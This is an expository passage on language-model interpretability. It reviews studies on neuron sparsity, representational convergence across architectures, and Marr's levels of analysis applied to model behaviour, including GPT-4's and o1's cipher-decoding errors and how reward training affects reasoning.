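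Several studies in 2026 challenged this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that describing a model's activity takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence, such as a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. That evidence came largely from InceptionV1, an early image network in which almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. Cammarata attributed this to flaws in the architecture. With later design improvements and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata called the general claim a working hypothesis.

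The claim for language models is that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested sparsity in 23 open models by measuring how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so a researcher still has many more to read in a larger model.

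Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) also returned to neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looking at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

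A neuron can have a clear job in one model without having a counterpart in another. The new findings are therefore consistent with the low figure for universal neurons, but they suggest a better way to check it, which is to compare the neurons' outputs. Two neurons might fire on different texts and still add the same word, and this comparison would count them as a match. Cammarata's account also implies that the architecture strongly influences how a network divides its work among its neurons. If so, when the neurons of two networks match one to one, the networks' design may be as much the reason as their task.

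### Shared data and shared architecture

Shuffling the captions removes similarity that arises by chance, but not similarity that arises because the models share training data or a design, and large models often share both.

Copies of the same files can't explain the match between pictures and text, because some of the image models had learned from images alone and still matched every language model better than chance. Parts of separately trained models can also work together. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another, with a simple adapter in between. The combination worked well, even though one network had learned from ImageNet and the other from photographs of places. Luca Moschella and colleagues later connected the first half of a model trained on English to the second half of one trained on French, without training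 any adapter.

But these datasets all reflect human habits, because people choose what to photograph and write about, and they tend to choose the same things. The probabilities in Huh and colleagues' derivation are those of the training data, so even a perfect learner would recover the statistics of what people record, which may differ from those of the world. If we count this selection as part of the shared problem, then the problem is to model what people put online. Animals don't face that problem, so the result would do little to explain why networks resemble brains. Huh and colleagues used ready-made models, so they could not vary the data to find out how much the selection matters.

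Architecture is harder to rule out. The comparison between pictures and text used 12 language models and 17 image models, all of them transformers. Pixels and words look so different that a shared design is unlikely to produce the match without training, but it may well make the match closer. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers favour certain designs, partly because these run well on existing chips.

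Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, kept the objective fixed and varied the models' inputs. A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action. Each of theirs combined a fixed image network from earlier work with a transformer trained to predict the image network's next output. They chose one model as a reference and compared its transformer's activity with that of the others. Similarity to the reference generally rose during training when the image network was also a transformer, even one trained in a quite different way, but stayed low when it was a convolutional network.

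Li and colleagues take this as a sign that architecture strongly limits convergence. Poor performance could also explain the difference when the task was pushing an object into place, since a poor solution is unlikely to resemble a good one. The convolutional version succeeded in only 26 per cent of those trials, compared with 90 per cent for the reference model. Poor performance can't explain the result in a maze, where the convolutional version succeeded 76 per cent of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer versions, and was still the least similar to the reference. But the part that learned to predict was a transformer in every version, and the image networks differed in their training as well as their design, so the experiment can't show that the architecture was responsible.

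## Using Marr's levels to study language models

Similarity scores can show that two large models encode their inputs alike, but they don't explain why either model gives the answers it does. Some researchers use Marr's levels to explain those answers. They start with the problem a model is trained to solve, work out what tendencies that problem should produce, and look for them in the model's behaviour.

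### A network that plays Atari games

Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, suggest that debates about machine learning go round in circles because researchers lack a common framework. Their main example is the deep Q-network (DQN), a system that learns to play Atari video games. At the computational level, its goal is to choose the moves that earn the most reward. In simplified form, the Bellman equation expresses this goal:

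$$Q(s,a)=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of making move $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At the algorithmic level, DQN uses Q-learning, which repeatedly moves the estimated value of a move towards the points it earns plus $\gamma$ times the value of the best next move. Suppose the network values a move at 5, the move earns 1 point, the best next move is worth 5, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The target is then $1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$, so the network raises its estimate slightly. Another algorithm, SARSA, uses the value of the move the player actually makes next, which may not be the best one. The implementation level covers the software, including the network's architecture and its store of past experiences.

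Gary Marcus criticised DQN for not really knowing what a ball or a paddle is. Hamrick and Mohamed point out that this criticism could be about either the system's goal or its convolutional network. The system earns points for winning but not for discovering objects, and the network's way of encoding a picture may not suit separate objects. Only the criticism of the network concerns deep learning.

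In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) object that this analysis describes the learning process, not the trained network. We can know that DQN learns its weights by Q-learning without knowing whether the trained network tracks the ball or what steps it uses to pick a move. The learning process and the trained network can be described separately at all three levels.

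### A method for each level

Ku and colleagues propose studying language models with methods that psychologists and neuroscientists developed for minds and brains. At the computational level, one can check a model's answers against the rules that an ideal solution must obey, much as Marr checked the cash register against the rules of shopping. Probabilities, for instance, must satisfy

$$P(A)+P(B)=P(A\text{ and }B)+P(A\text{ or }B).$$

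If a model gives rain a 60 per cent chance, wind 50 per cent and both together 40 per cent, the rules of probability require it to give a 70 per cent chance to at least one of them occurring. GPT-4's judgements broke rules like this systematically, much as people's do. Ku and colleagues treat these departures from the rules as clues to what needs explaining at the other levels.

At the algorithmic level, researchers look at patterns of error. Vision-language models easily find an object with a distinctive feature, but when only a combination of features identifies the target, they do worse as the number of distractors grows. They also mix up features, for example reporting a red circle after seeing a red square and a blue circle. People make similar mistakes, which suggests that both people and models process several objects at once and sometimes assign features to the wrong object.

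Another method is to ask a model for similarity judgements and turn them into a map, as Shepard did. GPT-3 judged musical notes to be less similar the further apart they were, except that similarity rose again at an octave. The resulting map is a helix, as it is for people, although GPT-3 was trained only on text. This is limited evidence about the model's internal representation, because books on music explain that notes an octave apart sound alike, and a model could repeat this without encoding pitch as a helix.

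At the implementation level, researchers use methods such as activation patching, in which they replace the activity at one place in a network and check whether the output changes. This has helped them find "induction heads", attention heads that locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Ku and colleagues compare activation patching to optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control chosen cells in an animal's brain.

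### A prediction from next-word prediction

The best test of this approach comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which argues that to understand a language model we should ask what problem shaped it, as biologists do with animals. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them months later. They do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, a related species that depends much less on buried seeds. Language models are trained to predict the next word of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues predicted that traces of that task would show up even when people use the models for something quite different.

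One of their examples is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. Decoding it is mechanical, and it shouldn't matter whether the hidden message is a likely sentence. But a language model looks for a probable output given the input, and by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

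The first factor on the right measures how well the coded message fits a candidate answer. For a perfect decoder, this factor is zero for every sentence except the correct one, so the second factor, how common the sentence is, makes no difference. A trained network only estimates the fit, and usually gives wrong answers a small probability.

Suppose the right sentence has a fit of 0.9 and a wrong one has a fit of 0.001. If the wrong sentence is 100 times as common in ordinary text, multiplying fit by relative frequency gives it a score of 0.1, still below the right sentence's 0.9. If it is 10,000 times as common, its score rises to 10 and it beats the right sentence. McCoy and colleagues explicitly place this argument at Marr's computational level. It is about the problem, and they don't claim that models calculate these two factors.

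GPT-4's mistakes largely fit the argument. For example, when the correct decoding of a message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

To vary the probability of the answers, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words to make a third, still less probable set. They also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and that the probability of the input would matter too, but less. These are some of GPT-4's scores, including the counting result as Ku and colleagues report it:

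| Task | What varies | More probable or common case | Less probable or common case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the letters in a list | Answer is 30 or 29 | 97% | 17% |
| Decode a shift cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common or rare version | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a shift cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

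The scores McCoy and colleagues reported are now out of date, since they tested GPT-4 as it was in June 2023, mostly without asking it to work step by step. They claimed only that language models would find some cases harder than others, not that the tasks were beyond them. One can test that difference in difficulty only on a model that still makes mistakes.

The results fit the predictions well, but objectives other than next-word prediction might also produce them. A person reading a letter with smudged ink guesses likely words too. Any system that knows a language and isn't sure what it has read should do the same, whatever objective shaped it.

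The effect of task frequency is more distinctive. GPT-4 decoded text much more accurately when each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet than when it had been shifted 2. The 13-place shift is about 60 times as common online, because people use it to hide spoilers. Someone who understood the cipher would have no trouble switching between the two shifts, and might well find a shift of 2 easier.

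### Reasoning models and a related test

OpenAI had also trained o1 to reason through problems before answering, which made it a useful follow-up. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview version on some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of a task. For example, it scored 100 per cent when forming acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9 per cent when using the second.

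But its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable. It also tended to generate more hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable.

Some of the old weaknesses reappeared when the tasks got harder. The model sorted ordinary lists about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but it did substantially better in alphabetical order when every word began with *i*, so that the first letter didn't help. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 equally well if the message was a likely sentence, but not if it was an unlikely one.

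McCoy and colleagues attribute o1's improvement to its training in reasoning and its remaining errors to its training in next-word prediction. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because they could also have credited the new training if o1 had lost its sensitivity to probability altogether. The theory would be easier to test if they specified in advance how much of this sensitivity should remain after a given amount of each kind of training.

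Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, ran a related test on several models, of which only GPT-4o had much success. They used both English and nonsense words, with 25 texts of each kind. The table gives the share of texts that GPT-4o got exactly right when free to explain its work:

| Task | Words | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode | English | 100% | 80% | 68% |
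| Decode | Nonsense | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encode | English | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encode | Nonsense | 4% | 0% | 4% |

Musawi and Lu blame contamination, meaning the model had already seen similar material in training. Ciphers with a shift of 3 are common online, and the model may have memorised how some English words look when enciphered.

The decoding and encoding results in the table seem to have different explanations. In decoding, the model did better on English words at every shift, including shifts it had probably seldom seen. A preference for probable answers explains this better than memorised words do. In encoding, the model did better on English words only at a shift of 3, where memorisation would help most. A preference for probable answers can't help with encoding, because the correct answer looks like gibberish whether or not the input is English. These explanations are tentative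 because there were so few texts and so many scores were near zero.

GPT-4o was also better at writing out the code than at using it. When Musawi and Lu asked it for a table of which letter stands for which, every letter in its tables was correct, but it often still got the message wrong. An analysis of the training objective can predict that these errors will be more common with improbable text, but it doesn't identify the step at which they happen.

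### What problem does the finished model solve?

Next-word prediction is only the first stage of training. Developers then train models on human preferences and, for reasoning, on rewards for correct answers. McCoy and colleagues left preference training out of their 2023 analysis because next-word prediction takes up much more of the process. In the paper on o1, they concluded that a full account has to include every kind of training a model has had.

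Rewards for correct answers don't define a single problem either. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that several training methods amount to maximising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}h\big(p(x)\big),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model answers question $x$ correctly, $N$ is the number of questions, and $h$ is an increasing function that depends on the method.

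The choice of $h$ affects how much an improvement on each question counts. Suppose training could raise the success rate on a hard question from 1 to 2 per cent, or on an easier question from 50 to 60 per cent. If $h(p)=p$, the improvement on the easier question counts ten times as much. If $h(p)=\log p$, which is close to what one common method uses, the improvement on the hard question counts nearly four times as much. Two laboratories could therefore both reward correct answers and still set their models different problems.

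None of these objectives rewards text just for being probable. A correct count of 29 gets the same reward as a correct count of 30. But this training starts with a model that has already learned to predict text, and it may mostly use abilities the model already has.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 arithmetic problems that a small model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after being rewarded for correct answers. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once, and on average 23.5 per cent of its samples were correct. So the rewards had mainly made the model more likely to use solutions it could already produce.

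Sixty-four attempts is generous, since a model that solves a problem only 5 per cent of the time has a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once. The experiment also used one small model and fairly easy problems, and the same paper found that longer training produced a modest but real improvement in reasoning. If its main result holds more widely, next-word prediction largely determines which solutions a model has available, and later training with rewards changes how often it uses each one. That would explain why o1 improved so much and still did better with probable text.

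Training on human preferences can leave a similar mixture. Ku and colleagues describe a version of a psychological test for hidden associations. GPT-4 warned against stereotypes when asked directly whether women are bad managers, but when asked to match words with either "Julia" or "Ben", it tended to match *home* and *wedding* with Julia and *office* and *salary* with Ben. The preference training had apparently changed its answers to direct questions more than the associations it had learned from text.

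Researchers can get around the difficulty by studying one ability at a time. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) compare the training objective to reproduction in evolution. Natural selection may favor only reproduction, but biologists still study vision and memory separately.

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) apply Marr's levels to factual recall, which they define as taking a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", and supplying the missing item, "Paris". They distinguish this *capacity* from the behaviour taken as evidence of it, because a model might give the right answer for other reasons, such as a misleading regularity in its training data.

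They also ask, as Marr did, why the system has the capacity. They answer that a chatbot's users expect true information, which encourages factual recall. But a model that only predicts text also predicts better if it has learned that "Paris" often follows "the capital of France is". Either objective could produce the ability, so finding it in a model doesn't show which one did. Similarly, a person and a language model may both recall facts but have learned to do so for different reasons.

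### Disagreements about the levels

Researchers who use Marr's levels disagree about what belongs at each level. Ku et al. put both circuits and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level. He et al. also put circuits there, but they put sparse autoencoders at the algorithmic level because they concern representations. Davies and Khakzar put both at the algorithmic level.

Which level a study addresses depends largely on what it claims. He et al. give the example of a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. Saying that the model finds the subject, checks whether it is singular or plural, and chooses the matching verb describes an algorithm, while saying that certain neurons encode whether the subject is plural describes an implementation. A study of one circuit could support either statement, or both, so calling it a circuit study doesn't identify the level.

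Vilas and colleagues illustrate the difference with a possible algorithm for factual recall. The model first raises the scores of words associated with France, such as "Paris" and "euro". It also raises the scores of words associated with capitals, such as "Paris" and "Rome". When it adds the scores, "Paris" has the highest total because it is associated with both.

One proposal adds a level for basic operations between the algorithm and the network's physical parts, much as Marr and Poggio had a separate level for mechanisms in 1976. The basic operation here is a kind of memory in which one set of weights detects a pattern and a paired set supplies the associated information. Either attention or the part of a transformer that handles each position separately could carry it out.

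The same kind of network can belong at different levels in different studies. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) uses logic and grammar to describe the problems that human minds solve, and neural networks to describe how minds approximate the solutions. Here the network is an account of the mind's algorithm. When researchers study a language model, its units and weights implement an algorithm that the researchers have yet to discover.

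The disagreement about the computational level is more serious. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) extend Marr's scheme to assess whether an AI system could be conscious. They equate his computational level with a system's input–output behaviour. They mention the system's goal, but not why that goal is right given the system's surroundings, the same omission Bechtel and Shagrir complained about in 2015.

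Chandaria and colleagues leave out Marr's "why" because they want each level to be a coarser description of the one below, so that fixing all the physical details of a system also fixes its algorithm and behaviour. Those details don't fix the "why". Two identical adding machines could total prices in a shop and working hours in an office, and inspecting their parts wouldn't reveal why addition is the right operation in either place. The omission may do no harm if the question is which features of a system consciousness depends on.

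Describing what a system computes without explaining why does more harm when the aim is to explain a language model. A complete table of GPT-4's answers would show that it counted to 30 more reliably than to 29. But researchers had to consider the training objective to think of looking for that difference, and to predict similar differences on tasks nobody had tried yet.

### Working down from the problem

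He and colleagues think that research on the insides of AI models has neglected the computational level. They quote Horace Barlow's 1961 remark that a wing would be very puzzling to anyone who didn't know that birds fly, although Marr later criticised Barlow's account of "bug detectors". Their own example is deception. Before looking for the circuit behind it, researchers need to say what counts as lying for a language model, and when a false answer is a lie rather than a mistake.

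A complete map of a language model's parts would not be enough to explain its behavior. Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in the tiny worm *C. elegans*, and the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves. Finding the part of a language model that carries a fact can also be misleading. Vilas and colleagues describe a study in which changing that part did not reliably change the fact, although it had seemed the obvious place to intervene.

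The search for the right circuit may also be too hard. A model with 1,000 parts has $2^{1000}$ possible circuits, or about $10^{301}$. Nobody could check them all, and a method that reliably finds the right one without doing so may not exist. In 2024, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and a colleague studied the limits that complexity theory places on reverse-engineering neural networks. Vilas and colleagues cite this work as one reason to think it may not be feasible to find explanations of a large model in terms of its smallest parts.

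Limits of this kind often concern the hardest cases, so researchers may still be able to find a particular circuit in a particular model. But the limits make it more valuable to know what to look for. For example, McCoy and colleagues' analysis suggests looking for the influence of probable text when a model decodes a cipher, as well as for a circuit that shifts letters.

Starting at the computational level also has risks. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki objects that words such as "memory" are older than neuroscience, and that the brain may have no single mechanism corresponding to them. Likewise, a language model may have no single mechanism corresponding to "deception". Vilas and colleagues therefore recommend using what is known about a model's parts to revise the description of the problem, as well as the other way round.
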